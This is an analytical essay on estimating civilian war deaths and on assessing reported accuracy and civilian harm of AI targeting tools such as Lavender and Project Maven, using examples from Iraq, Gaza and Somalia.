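Suppose a hospital list has 60 names, a list of obituaries has 50, and 30 people are on both. Together the lists name 80 people. Of the 50 people with obituaries, 30 are also on the hospital list, which suggests that the hospital list contains 60% of all deaths. If 60 names are 60% of the total, 100 people died, and 20 of them are on neither list. In general, if the lists have *n*₁ and *n*₂ names, and *m* names are on both:

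estimated deaths = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The less the lists overlap, the more deaths are probably missing from both. But this holds only if being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. If families who take their dead to hospital are also more likely to post obituaries, the overlap might be 40 instead of 30. The estimate would then be 75, even though 100 people had died.

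Missed matches have the opposite effect. If different spellings hide 5 of the 30 true matches, the estimate rises to 120. The estimate excludes deaths that neither list could have included. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, which used this method, states that its lists may have missed deaths in small towns and outlying regions.

Uneven coverage causes errors too. Suppose 1,000 people die in large incidents and 1,000 in small ones, and two independent lists each include 90% of the deaths in large incidents and 30% of those in small ones. Each list then has 1,200 names, with 900 names on both, so the formula gives 1,600 deaths instead of 2,000. Estimating deaths in large and small incidents separately gives the right answer for each. For the two Iraqi sources above, the simple formula gives about 112,000 deaths, only 6,000 more than the sources contain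 combined. That is probably too low if the press and the military both found large incidents more easily.

With a third list, researchers can estimate how far the lists depend on one another. Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, used hospital records, an online form on which relatives reported deaths to the ministry, and obituaries on social media. (The obituary list extended earlier work by Airwars, which says in *Civilian Casualties* that it compared names from open sources with the official lists.) They fitted several models with different assumptions about dependence between the lists and averaged the results. They estimated 64,260 deaths from injury by 30 June 2024, with an interval of 55,298 to 78,525, and concluded that the ministry had missed 41% of these deaths.

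The survey's 35% is similar, and Spagat and Pedersen treat the agreement as a rare confirmation of both methods. The agreement is meaningful because the survey did not use the ministry's data, while two of the three lists came from the ministry. But the two estimates end six months apart, and they agree less well once that gap is considered. A 41% shortfall in June 2024 means the ministry's count was missing about 26,000 deaths. In January 2025 the survey's central estimate also exceeded the ministry's count by about 26,000. If both estimates were exactly right, the ministry's total grew by about as much as the true toll in the second half of 2024.

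This matters when extending the undercount to later periods. Acosta, Alburez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *War, So Much War… Death, How Much Death*, assumed that the ministry went on missing about 40% of deaths. From the 67,160 deaths it had recorded by October 2025, they estimated a toll of more than 115,000, with a range of 104,000 to 129,000. If the number of unrecorded deaths had instead stayed at 26,000, the toll would have been about 93,000. The two earlier estimates are too uncertain to show which assumption is better, but the choice changes the total by more than 20,000 deaths.

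### The dispute over Iraq

In a household survey published in the Lancet in 2006, Gilbert Burnham and colleagues estimated that about 601,000 Iraqis had died violently since the invasion. Two years later, the Iraq Family Health Survey, a household survey run by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization, put the number for the same period at 151,000 (interval 104,000 to 223,000), about a quarter of the earlier estimate.

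Spagat compared all the sources that covered the war from its beginning. He recalculated the estimates where he could, using the same population figures for each. Surveys in Iraq had not separated civilians from fighters, so he added fighters to Iraq Body Count's civilian totals to make them comparable. These are his figures up to mid-2006. The University Collaborative survey, which covered the war up to 2011, appears three times because its interviewers asked about household deaths, siblings' deaths, and whether the family had a death certificate.

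| Source | Violent deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| University Collaborative survey, household deaths with certificates | 62,000 | 35,000–94,000 |
| University Collaborative survey, siblings | 71,000 | 50,000–95,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey, unadjusted | 73,000 | not available |
| Iraq Body Count with fighters added | 77,000 | none (a count) |
| University Collaborative survey, all household deaths | 110,000 | 67,000–160,000 |
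| Iraq Family Health Survey, adjusted | 150,000 | 110,000–230,000 |
| 2006 Lancet survey, recalculated | 670,000 | 440,000–930,000 |

Burnham's team interviewed 1,849 households in only 47 places, while the Iraq Family Health Survey covered 9,345 households in 971 places. With so few places, each one has a large influence on the result. Households in one of the 47 places reported 24 violent deaths in July 2006, after the survey's period had ended. Those deaths account for about 50,000 of Spagat's figure of 670,000.

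Sample size cannot be the whole explanation, because the University Collaborative survey had only 1,976 households in 100 places. Critics argued that the Lancet team had started from main streets, where bombs and gunfights were more common. This "main-street bias" resembles the complaint about Gaza. The American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham in 2009 for refusing to disclose essential facts about the Lancet survey's methods. His university suspended him for collecting information that identified interviewees after he had promised not to. Spagat also cites evidence, which the university did not investigate, that some of the data were fabricated.

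Another high estimate, from the polling company ORB, put violent deaths at just over a million by August 2007, about 80% of them in four central governorates. ORB's previous survey had asked about deaths in the family, a much wider group than the household, so one would expect a smaller share of people to report a death in the new survey. The share fell by a factor of five in southern governorates but rose in the four central ones.

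The Iraq Family Health Survey has problems too. Its staff could not reach some of the chosen places, and they assumed that the missing ones in Baghdad were about four times as violent as those they had visited. They chose that ratio so that Baghdad's share of deaths would match Iraq Body Count's. They then multiplied the result by 1.6 because families might have left deaths out. Together the two adjustments raised the estimate from 73,000 to about 150,000 deaths. The adjusted estimate is therefore not fully independent of the incident record, and if Iraq Body Count recorded a larger share of the deaths in Baghdad than elsewhere, the Baghdad adjustment was too large.

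Spagat concludes that the surveys without serious flaws agree with Iraq Body Count once fighters are included. He is not a neutral judge, since he co-wrote Iraq Body Count's own account of its methods and led the Gaza survey. Calling surveys sound partly because they agree also risks circularity, but the missing disclosures and the concentration on main roads are faults whatever death toll a survey produces. The remaining sources agree only roughly. Over the full period each one covers, their estimates range from 0.83 to 1.9 times the extended Iraq Body Count figure, so the highest ratio is more than twice the lowest.

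A survey is not automatically the better source, because the advantage of random sampling depends on interviewers going where the sampling plan sends them. Outsiders can check that only if the researchers publish enough data. The Gaza researchers published theirs, which is how critics found the unusual teams.

### What each method leaves out

To evaluate an AI targeting tool, evaluators need to know how many civilians died in the strikes it contributed to. This requires a reliable total of deaths, as well as knowing whether each victim was a civilian and which strike killed them.

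| | Incident record | Household survey | Capture–recapture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total violent deaths | Usually too low | Estimated | Estimated |
| Civilian or fighter | Often recorded | Usually not asked | Only for listed deaths |
| Which strike | Often recorded | Usually not asked | Only for listed deaths |
| Non-violent deaths | No | Estimated | Only if the lists include them |

The Gaza survey did not ask where people had died, and its results do not separate fighters from civilians. Researchers could add questions about both, but families may have good reasons not to say that a son was a fighter. Surveys of this size can describe a war, but studying individual strikes would require a larger sample. The survey covered roughly one in 220 residents, so a strike that killed five people had at most about a 2% chance of appearing in it.

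Incident records contain the right kind of information but have many gaps. Iraq Body Count has the victim's age and sex for only a third of the deaths it records, and can identify the attacker for about a quarter. When American forces closed off a town, reporters could not document separate incidents, and hospitals could provide only totals afterwards. Those deaths are included in the war's toll without being linked to a particular strike.

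### How uneven recording biases a comparison

Suppose two tools are used for 100 strikes each, one in a city with hospitals and journalists and the other in a remote district. Both sets of strikes kill 50 civilians. Recorders find 80% of the deaths in the city and 40% of those in the district:

| | City tool | District tool |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 100 |
| Civilians killed | 50 | 50 |
| True harm per strike | 0.5 | 0.5 |
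| Share of deaths recorded | 80% | 40% |
| Deaths recorded | 40 | 20 |
| Measured harm per strike | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The district tool appears to be twice as safe, although the two are equally harmful. If *h* is the true number of civilian deaths per strike and *p* is the share of deaths that recorders find, the measured harm is *p* × *h*. The ratio between two tools is then

measured ratio = (*h*₁ / *h*₂) × (*p*₁ / *p*₂)

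The bias is the ratio of the recording rates. If 80% of civilian deaths are recorded in the city and 40% in the district, the ratio is 2, so the district tool could kill twice as many civilians per strike as the city tool and still get the same score. The bias disappears only if the rates are equal. A record that includes 30% of deaths everywhere is therefore better for ranking tools than one that includes 80% in some places and 40% in others, even though its totals are much further from the truth.

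Sloboda and colleagues show that Iraq Body Count's figures were higher than those of the Iraqi health ministry and the US Department of Defense, but rose and fell with them. The trends would match if each source missed a fairly constant share of deaths, but also if their coverage got better and worse at the same times, for instance because violence kept them all from collecting information.

Recording rates can differ even when two tools are used in the same place, because small incidents are easier to miss. Suppose two tools are each used for 100 strikes. Fifty of the first tool's strikes kill one civilian each, and five of the second tool's strikes kill ten each. Recorders find 40% of the single deaths and all of the large incidents. The measured harm is then 0.2 deaths per strike for the first tool and 0.5 for the second, although both killed 50 people. The recorded share of the first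 tool's strikes that harmed any civilian is also too low, at 20% instead of 50%. This bias would make a tool paired with small, precise weapons look less harmful for a reason unrelated to whom it marked as targets.

The civilian share of deaths has its own version of the problem. The formula for wrong labels in the discussion of drone strikes assumed that everyone who died was in the record. If recorders label everyone correctly but find a share *p* of dead civilians and a share *q* of dead fighters, and the true civilian share is *c*, then

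measured share = *cp* / (*cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*)

If half the dead are civilians, and recorders find 80% of the dead civilians but only 40% of the dead fighters, the measured civilian share is 67%. Low coverage doesn't distort this share if it is equally low for both groups, because the two rates cancel out.

*Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, 2025) corrects for unrecorded deaths by dividing recorded deaths by the recording rate, which it allows to differ by age and sex. In the example of the two tools, dividing 0.4 by 80% and 0.2 by 40% gives 0.5 for both. Because nobody knows the rates exactly, the paper uses a range of plausible values and carries the uncertainty through to the result.

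The Gaza survey gives an idea of how large that uncertainty would be. Its interval for violent deaths among people from North Gaza, one of the five governorates, is 7,050 to 18,300. If an incident record listed 5,000 deaths among the same people, it would have captured between 27% and 71% of them. A measured 0.2 civilian deaths per strike would then mean a true figure between 0.28 and 0.73. That range is too wide to show whether the district tool is safer or more dangerous than the city one. This calculation still understates the uncertainty, because the survey grouped people by where they had lived before the war, not where they died, and its totals include fighters.

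Researchers could measure the recording rate more directly by asking families for the name, date and place of each death, then checking whether that death appears in the incident record. The share of deaths that appeared there would be the recording rate for that area. The numbers would still be small, since the survey found only 35 violent deaths among people from Rafah. If 14 of them were in the record, the rate would be 40%, give or take 16 percentage points, before allowing for deaths in the same strike. The interviewers would also have to collect names during a war, when a list of the dead and their relatives could put the survivors at risk.

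## Accuracy figures reported for Lavender and Project Maven

In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), another joint investigation with Local Call, six Israeli intelligence officers described the army's tool for rating residents of Gaza. They put its error rate at about 10%, the best-known such figure for an AI targeting tool. The figure came from checking names on a list, not from counting the dead.

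### What the 10% measured

Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff took a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected as targets and checked them by hand. They judged that it had correctly identified 90% of them as militants. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the software had picked each person.

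The 10% is therefore a misidentification rate, and it doesn't count fighters Lavender missed. If the sample contained 300 people, the true rate could be between about 7% and 13% because of random error alone. At its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people, so between 2,400 and 5,000 of them would have been mistakes.

Nobody has said how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, and the officers' accounts of the timing conflict. One said the army gave up bombing junior militants on a large scale after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. That would put most of these attacks before the army approved the lists. Another said the army began, a few weeks later, tracking everyone Lavender had marked so it could bomb them at home.

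The standard for a correct answer is less clear than the sample size. The reporters write that the check tested people's "affiliation with Hamas", but later in the article they write that the 10% wrongly identified were not members of Hamas's military wing at all. These are different tests, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed its police. One officer asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who used to belong to it, is an operative. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. He thought this made the software more likely to pick out civilians, because it had learned from people who communicate as civilians do.

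The choice of test could easily double the error rate. Suppose a sample of 300 contained 240 men with a lasting combat role, 15 members of the military wing without one, 15 police officers and civil defence workers, and 30 people with no connection to Hamas:

| Standard | Correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with Hamas | 270 | 10% |
| Member of the military wing | 255 | 15% |
| Lasting combat role, as the ICRC requires | 240 | 20% |

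Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) gives an extreme example of a loose standard, a tool that looks for males of fighting age connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. Such a tool could do well on the first test, but an analyst would learn little from its output about whether the army is allowed to attack a person.

The 10% also applies to one cut-off at one time. A senior officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the number of people marked depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army used a broader definition, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. If the original cut-off produced 20,000 names, 90% of them correct, and a lower one added 17,000 names, 60% of them correct, the error rate for the whole list would be 24%, though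 officers might still quote the 10% from the original sample.

The same officer defended the tool, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The comparison is fair, because a 10% error rate is bad only if people would have done better. But the reporters give no error rate for human analysts. In earlier wars, analysts had investigated a few dozen senior commanders one by one and had never had to sort tens of thousands of junior members.

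### The army's reply

The IDF, Israel's military, told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The IDF denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with an Israeli officer's statements before the war. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the head of data science at Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, gave a presentation in February 2023 about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology. The officer said that his unit ranked the results and chose a threshold, but stressed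 that people made the final decisions.

There is less evidence about how carefully analysts examined each name. It consists mainly of anonymous officers' accounts and an official statement that contradicts them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. If analysts did examine every name, the 10% figure describes only the software's raw output, and the error rate among the people approved for attack was lower.

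If the officers are right, the review hardly changed the error rate. They said that for junior targets they only checked that the person was male, often by listening to his voice, and that this took about 20 seconds. Suppose 10 of 100 names are wrong and two of those are women. The check removes the two women and leaves 8 wrong names out of 98, or about 8%. The senior officer said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and the check would miss all of these.

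The army also told the Washington Post, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that if anything its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy" of its work. Testing that claim would require an error rate from before the army used the tools, based on the same definition of an operative.

### How 10% becomes 77.5%

Suppose an army strikes 100 people whom a tool has marked, 10 of them wrongly, and each strike also kills three civilian bystanders. The misidentification rate is 10%, but 310 of the 400 dead are civilians, or 77.5%. In general, if *e* is the misidentification rate and *b* is the number of civilian bystanders killed per strike,

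civilian share = (*e* + *b*) / (1 + *b*)

A tool that made no mistakes would have lowered the share only to 75%. It would have reduced the number of civilian deaths more, because each mistaken strike kills bystanders as well as the wrongly identified person. Without the ten mistaken strikes, 270 civilians would have died instead of 310.

One of the officers told +972 Magazine that the army allowed up to 15 expected bystander deaths for each junior militant, and another put the limit at 20. The senior officer said that the army hardly considered bystanders in the first week, and that the limit then fell from 15 to five before rising again. For senior commanders, the army approved more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions. One source said that it approved about 300 to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded a Hamas brigade. The reporters compare these limits with those in the American campaign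 against Islamic State, where the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, according to General Peter Gersten.

The IDF rejects this account. It says it assesses the expected harm for each strike individually and does not attack when that harm would be excessive.

| Bystanders killed per strike | Civilian share if 10% of targets are wrong | Civilian share if no targets are wrong |
|---|---|---|
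| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 75% |
| 5 | 85% | 83% |
| 15 | 94% | 94% |
| 20 | 96% | 95% |

The reported limits were maximums, so the last three rows do not estimate what happened in Gaza. They do show that the tool's accuracy has little effect on the civilian share once each strike kills several bystanders. The choice of weapon then matters more. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs against the junior targets marked by Lavender, to save expensive bombs, and that the unguided bombs usually destroyed the whole house. The IDF says most of its munitions were precision-guided and its aircraft can also release unguided bombs with high precision.

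To enforce a limit, officers had to estimate how many people were in a house. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* explains that the army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of the residents remained in each. The army then assumed that the same share remained in every house, so if half of a neighbourhood had left, it counted five people in a house that normally had ten.

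This method ignores the tendency of people who flee or shelter from bombing to gather together. Suppose ten houses had ten residents each, half of the people left, and the other 50 crowded into two of the houses. An estimate of five people per house would be right on average, but eight houses would be empty and two would hold 25 people each. An army that waits for its target to come home will only strike occupied houses. Each strike would comply with a limit of five while putting 25 people in danger.

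The army rarely tried to count the dead civilians afterwards, so its officers could not find out how far off the estimates were. For junior targets, it did not check whether the target had died, according to the part of the investigation republished by TRANSCEND Media Service. One officer said that he had "many times" attacked a house when the target was out. If the target is absent from 20 of the 100 houses in the earlier example, the misidentification rate stays at 10%, but 308 of the 380 dead (81%) are civilians.

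### When reviewers share the tool's mistakes

The reporters do not say what evidence the intelligence staff used to check their sample. Lavender uses surveillance data, including phone records and social connections. If the staff judged each case from the same data, they would have repeated some of the software's mistakes and counted them as correct.

Suppose a tool marks 100 people, and 25 of them are not operatives. Fifteen of the 25 are using phones that once belonged to an operative, which is one of the errors the officers described. The reviewers see years of calls to known militants in the same phone records and confirm all fifteen as operatives. They catch only the other ten mistakes, so they measure an error rate of 10% when the true rate is 25%.

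If *s* is the share of the tool's mistakes that reviewers repeat, and they never reject a real operative,

true error rate = measured error rate / (1 − *s*)

With a measured error rate of 10%, the true rate is 20% if reviewers repeat half of the system's mistakes, and 50% if they repeat four in five. A larger sample does not help, because reviewers would repeat the same share of mistakes in it. Reviewers can also reject real operatives, which may make the measured rate too high.

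There is no proof that this happened with Lavender, but the method that Human Rights Watch describes makes it a serious possibility. In "positive unlabeled learning", developers give the software a list of known or suspected members and a much larger set of people whose status is unknown. The software then looks for people in the second set who resemble those in the first. The developers have no list of confirmed civilians to test it on, so someone has to decide later which people it classified correctly. If the original list includes police officers, the software learns to pick police officers, and a reviewer who relies on the same list will mark those picks as correct.

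Outdated databases cause the same problem. The Australian magazine Inside Story also considers it possible that outdated intelligence led to the bombing of the school in Minab. If it did, a reviewer who looked up the building in the same database would have found the same outdated entry.

A better check would use evidence the tool never had. The personnel documents that Israel captured from Hamas, the source of the intelligence list of 47,653 names, might work for Lavender if nobody used them to train it.

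### Project Maven's image detection

A person can check whether a picture shows a truck by looking at it, but can't check membership of an armed group that way. Project Maven, an American military programme, began in 2017 with software that marked people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. The journalist Katrina Manson tells its history in her 2026 book *Project Maven*.

Even for this simpler task, the published figures seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats an early report that the software was about 80% accurate a week after combat trials began. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong.

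Both figures could be true if they measure different things. Suppose footage shows 100 vehicles, and the software marks 200 objects as vehicles, of which 80 are. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 60% of its marks are wrong. Or the first figure may have been too optimistic.

Accuracy figures also depend on the unit counted. In Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson explains that the early software assessed each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off. If the software marks a man in 150 of the 300 frames in which he appears, its detection rate is 50% when counted by frame but 100% when counted by person. Analysts found the flickering so distracting that they soon stopped using the software.

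Accuracy also fell when the scenery changed. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, reports that models with a success rate of 70% in Afghanistan had a rate of only 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The software also had trouble in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. An accuracy figure from one theatre of war is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in another. The review does not define "success", so the 30% could be the share of people the models detected or the share of their detections that were correct.

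An Air Force test shows that a tool's own confidence may not reveal such a drop. In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an official named Simpson says the software was right only 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence, because its developers had given it the wrong training data. Lavender's scores call for the same caution, since a score of 90 can be read as a 90% chance of membership only if somebody has checked that nine in ten people with that score are members.

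Good detection can protect civilians. *Point, click, destroy* describes an American drone strike that was about to begin when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him. When the Maven team later ran the same video through its software, the software detected the shepherd in less than a second. This is a single replayed case, but faster detection could prevent strikes in which an analyst notices a civilian too late.

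### A correctly detected vehicle

In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that the three men inside were farm workers going home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

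This would count as a success in a test of object detection, since the software marked a vehicle and there was one. If Barakat's account is right, everyone in it was a civilian. The picture showed the vehicle's shape and movement, and neither reveals who is inside. If 95% of a detector's marks are on real vehicles, and one vehicle in five in the area carries fighters, then 19% of its marks are on vehicles carrying fighters. Raising the detector's accuracy to 100% would increase this to 20%, because the remaining error comes from judging who is inside. In Barisha a person made that judgment, using a system that had drawn his attention to the vehicle.

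### Figures published in 2025 and 2026

Manson's figures appeared in 2026, but most describe older software. One is from later in Maven's history, long after the Americans began using it to help Ukraine, when it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. This counts mistakes by area, so it cannot be converted into a misidentification rate without the number of correct detections. Ten incorrect detections would be 91% of the total if there were one correct detection in the same square kilometre, but 20% if there were 40. Neither review of the book names who judged the detections. An incorrect detection here means a misidentified object, such as a rock marked as a tank, so the figure does not include a civilian's truck correctly marked as a truck.

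No accuracy figure for the current version of Maven is public. Via Satellite (2023) reported that an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which was overseeing Maven at the time, said in 2023 that the system's actual detection performance was classified. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven has since supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

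Other recent figures measure speed. An American official told Manson that large language models had made targeting five times faster, enough to identify and hit 5,000 targets a day. If the misidentification rate stayed the same, hitting five times as many targets would also mean five times as many mistakes.

A success rate for Ukrainian drones has the same limitation. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A failure here means that a drone did not engage its target, for example because of jamming or an unskilled operator. If operators send 100 drones and 10% of the chosen targets are really civilian vehicles, the drones would hit one or two of those vehicles at a 15% success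 rate and seven or eight at 75%.

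## Comparing civilian harm before and after an AI tool arrives

An AI tool can detect vehicles accurately and still lead an army to kill more civilians, for instance by making more strikes possible. Comparing civilian casualties before and after the army adopts the tool is a more direct way to judge its effect than measuring its accuracy. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, made this comparison for Project Maven in Somalia, using Airwars' records of strikes.

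American forces had been attacking al-Shabaab, an armed group in Somalia, with drones and special forces raids for over a decade. According to Manson's book, Maven's image-detection software arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase that American special forces used. Shabibi compared the two years before that month with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a news site's summary of the article, gives the main figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

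| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | up 32% |
| Strikes that killed or injured a civilian | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | up about 6 percentage points |

### Did strikes become more dangerous?

Civilian deaths tripled mainly because there were more strikes. If the 153 later strikes had killed an average of 0.39 civilians each, as the earlier ones did, they would have killed about 60. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and about 19 from more deaths per strike.

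Deaths per strike is the better measure of how careful the strikes were, but it can hide harm that a tool causes. Shabibi notes that the rise in strikes fits Maven's purpose, which was to find more targets faster. If Maven made the additional strikes possible, it contributed to the deaths they caused, even if each strike was no more dangerous than before.

The rise in deaths per strike could be chance. A single strike that killed 19 civilians would account for all of it. If each death were independent of the others, the 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates would run from 0.84 to 2.1, which includes 1, or no change. The interval should be wider than that because people often die together.

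One large incident has less influence on the share of strikes that harmed civilians. The article gives only rounded shares, but one in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and slightly more than one in five of 153 is about 31. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of strikes, the standard error of the difference is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

The measured rise, from 9 of 64 strikes to 31 of 153, is 6.2 percentage points. The standard error is 5.4 points, so the rise is 1.1 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 17. If "more than one in five" meant 34 strikes instead of 31, the rise would still be only 1.5 standard errors.

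A researcher would need about 600 strikes in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 14% to 20%. Airwars recorded only 217 strikes across both periods.

Shabibi rightly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But the same figures are only weak evidence that individual strikes became more harmful.

### Changes in the record

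The quality of the record may have changed between the two periods. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The records for the first three of the four years therefore rely heavily on one organisation's work, and those for the last year on another's. If recorders found 60% of civilian deaths in the first period and 79% in the second, the true number of deaths per strike did not change.

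The same Airwars page estimates that American forces killed 91 to 167 civilians in Somalia over almost 19 years. But the two minimums in the comparison add up to 104 deaths in four years, more than the minimum of 91 for the whole campaign. Either the comparison includes weakly documented incidents that Airwars leaves out of its main estimate, or Airwars has since revised its records.

It is not always clear who carried out a strike. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* notes that Somali officials have passed off covert American strikes as someone else's, and warns that researchers may attribute other countries' strikes to the United States.

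The official count is different. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, had admitted to only two civilian casualties there in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed by a strike near the town of El Buur on 1 April 2018. By that count, civilian deaths rose from zero to two after Maven arrived, or about one death for every 77 strikes in Airwars' data. The command's own documents also listed seven reports from the first half of 2019, none of which it accepted, alleging that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

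### Looser rules and other explanations

Shabibi names several other changes that may have contributed to the rise. Before 2017, American forces needed near-certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened those rules. His administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military began to rely more on private contractors. Semafor, a news site, describes the 2017 changes similarly and adds that they moved authority over strikes away from the White House.

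Looser rules could explain the whole pattern even if the software had no effect. They allow more strikes, including strikes with a higher risk to civilians. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps estimate that stricter rules saved civilian lives in Pakistan. The El Buur strike took place under the looser rules, and The Intercept (2023) found that the task force had mistaken the woman and child for one adult man. Better image detection might conceivably have prevented that mistake.

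One way to separate the rules from the software would be to find a second country where the rules changed in the same way but the software did not arrive. The following figures for the second country are invented:

| Share of strikes that harmed a civilian | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser rules and the software | 14% | 20% | +6 points |
| Looser rules only | 14% | 22% | +8 points |

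If the first country would otherwise have followed the second, the software reduced the harmful share by 2 points, even though the share rose after the software arrived. If the share in the second country had stayed at 14%, the software would account for the whole 6-point rise. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if nothing else made the two countries' shares change by different amounts and recording quality changed equally in both.

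Researchers could also look at the months between the rule change and Maven's arrival, when Somalia had the looser rules but not the software. That would avoid comparing two countries, but the period was short and would include few strikes.

The strongest test would compare strikes within one campaign. Commanders could run the software on a random selection of drone feeds and apply the same rules to every feed, with or without it. The two groups would then differ in approval rank, contractors or terrain only by chance. Comparing past strikes made with and without Maven would be easier but less reliable, since analysts may have used it for the more difficult cases.

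Even a good comparison of two periods understates a tool's effect if people rarely used it. If the tool changes the share of strikes that harm civilians by *d* percentage points when people use it, and they use it in a fraction *u* of strikes, the overall share changes by only *u* × *d* points. A tool that adds 6 points when used, but is used in only a quarter of strikes, would raise the overall share by 1.5 points, far too little to detect among 217 strikes. A comparison for Somalia may well have this problem, because analysts who tried the early software soon stopped using it. The software's poor detection rates in unfamiliar terrain are weak evidence of how it performed in Somalia, because developers first trained it on thousands of hours of footage from there.

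The war in Iran, by contrast, included more than enough strikes to study, but Maven supported nearly all of them, so there are hardly any strikes without the software to compare them with.

Palantir's Maven Smart System brings data from many sources into one program. Answering questions from Airwars and The Intercept, a Palantir spokesperson called the company's "superior technology" critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The quoted reply contains no figures, and it concerns a later system than the one that arrived in Somalia, since Palantir stepped in after Google left the project in 2018. According to Inside Story, the people who started Maven mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and do not seem to have thought much about civilian casualties. That might explain why nobody has published a measurement of civilian harm before the software arrived,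 against which Palantir's claim could be tested.

### Tying a strike to a tool

Researchers who want to compare strikes with and without Maven need to know which ones used it. The Pentagon rarely discloses this, and Shabibi reports that the number of Maven-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria is still classified. Suppose Maven had supported 76 of the 153 later strikes in Somalia. Those 76 could include all 31 harmful strikes or none of them, so the share of Maven-aided strikes that were harmful could be anywhere from 0% to 41%.

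A list of strikes that used the AI tool would not show what people would have done without it. If analysts had already found a target and the tool later marked it too, the strike would be on the list even though the tool may have had no effect on it.

Human observers had missed the vehicle near Barisha in October 2019, so without the software the helicopters would probably not have fired on Barakat and his two friends. A person still decided to attack, and the public does not know what he believed about the men in the vehicle.

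But nobody outside the military could have recorded Barisha as an AI-assisted strike at the time, because Maven's role became public only with Manson's book in 2026. The strike would not be listed in the military's records as harmful to civilians, since the military rejected Barakat's claim. A comparison based on official data could therefore include Barisha as a case in which AI found a target and the strike harmed no civilians.

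### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

The United States accepts that Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, killed in Iraq on the night of 2 February 2024, was a civilian, but it does not accept that AI was involved. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg about that night's strikes: "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." Airwars describes this as the first time the American military had publicly linked Maven to particular strikes.

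When Airwars and the Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore described.

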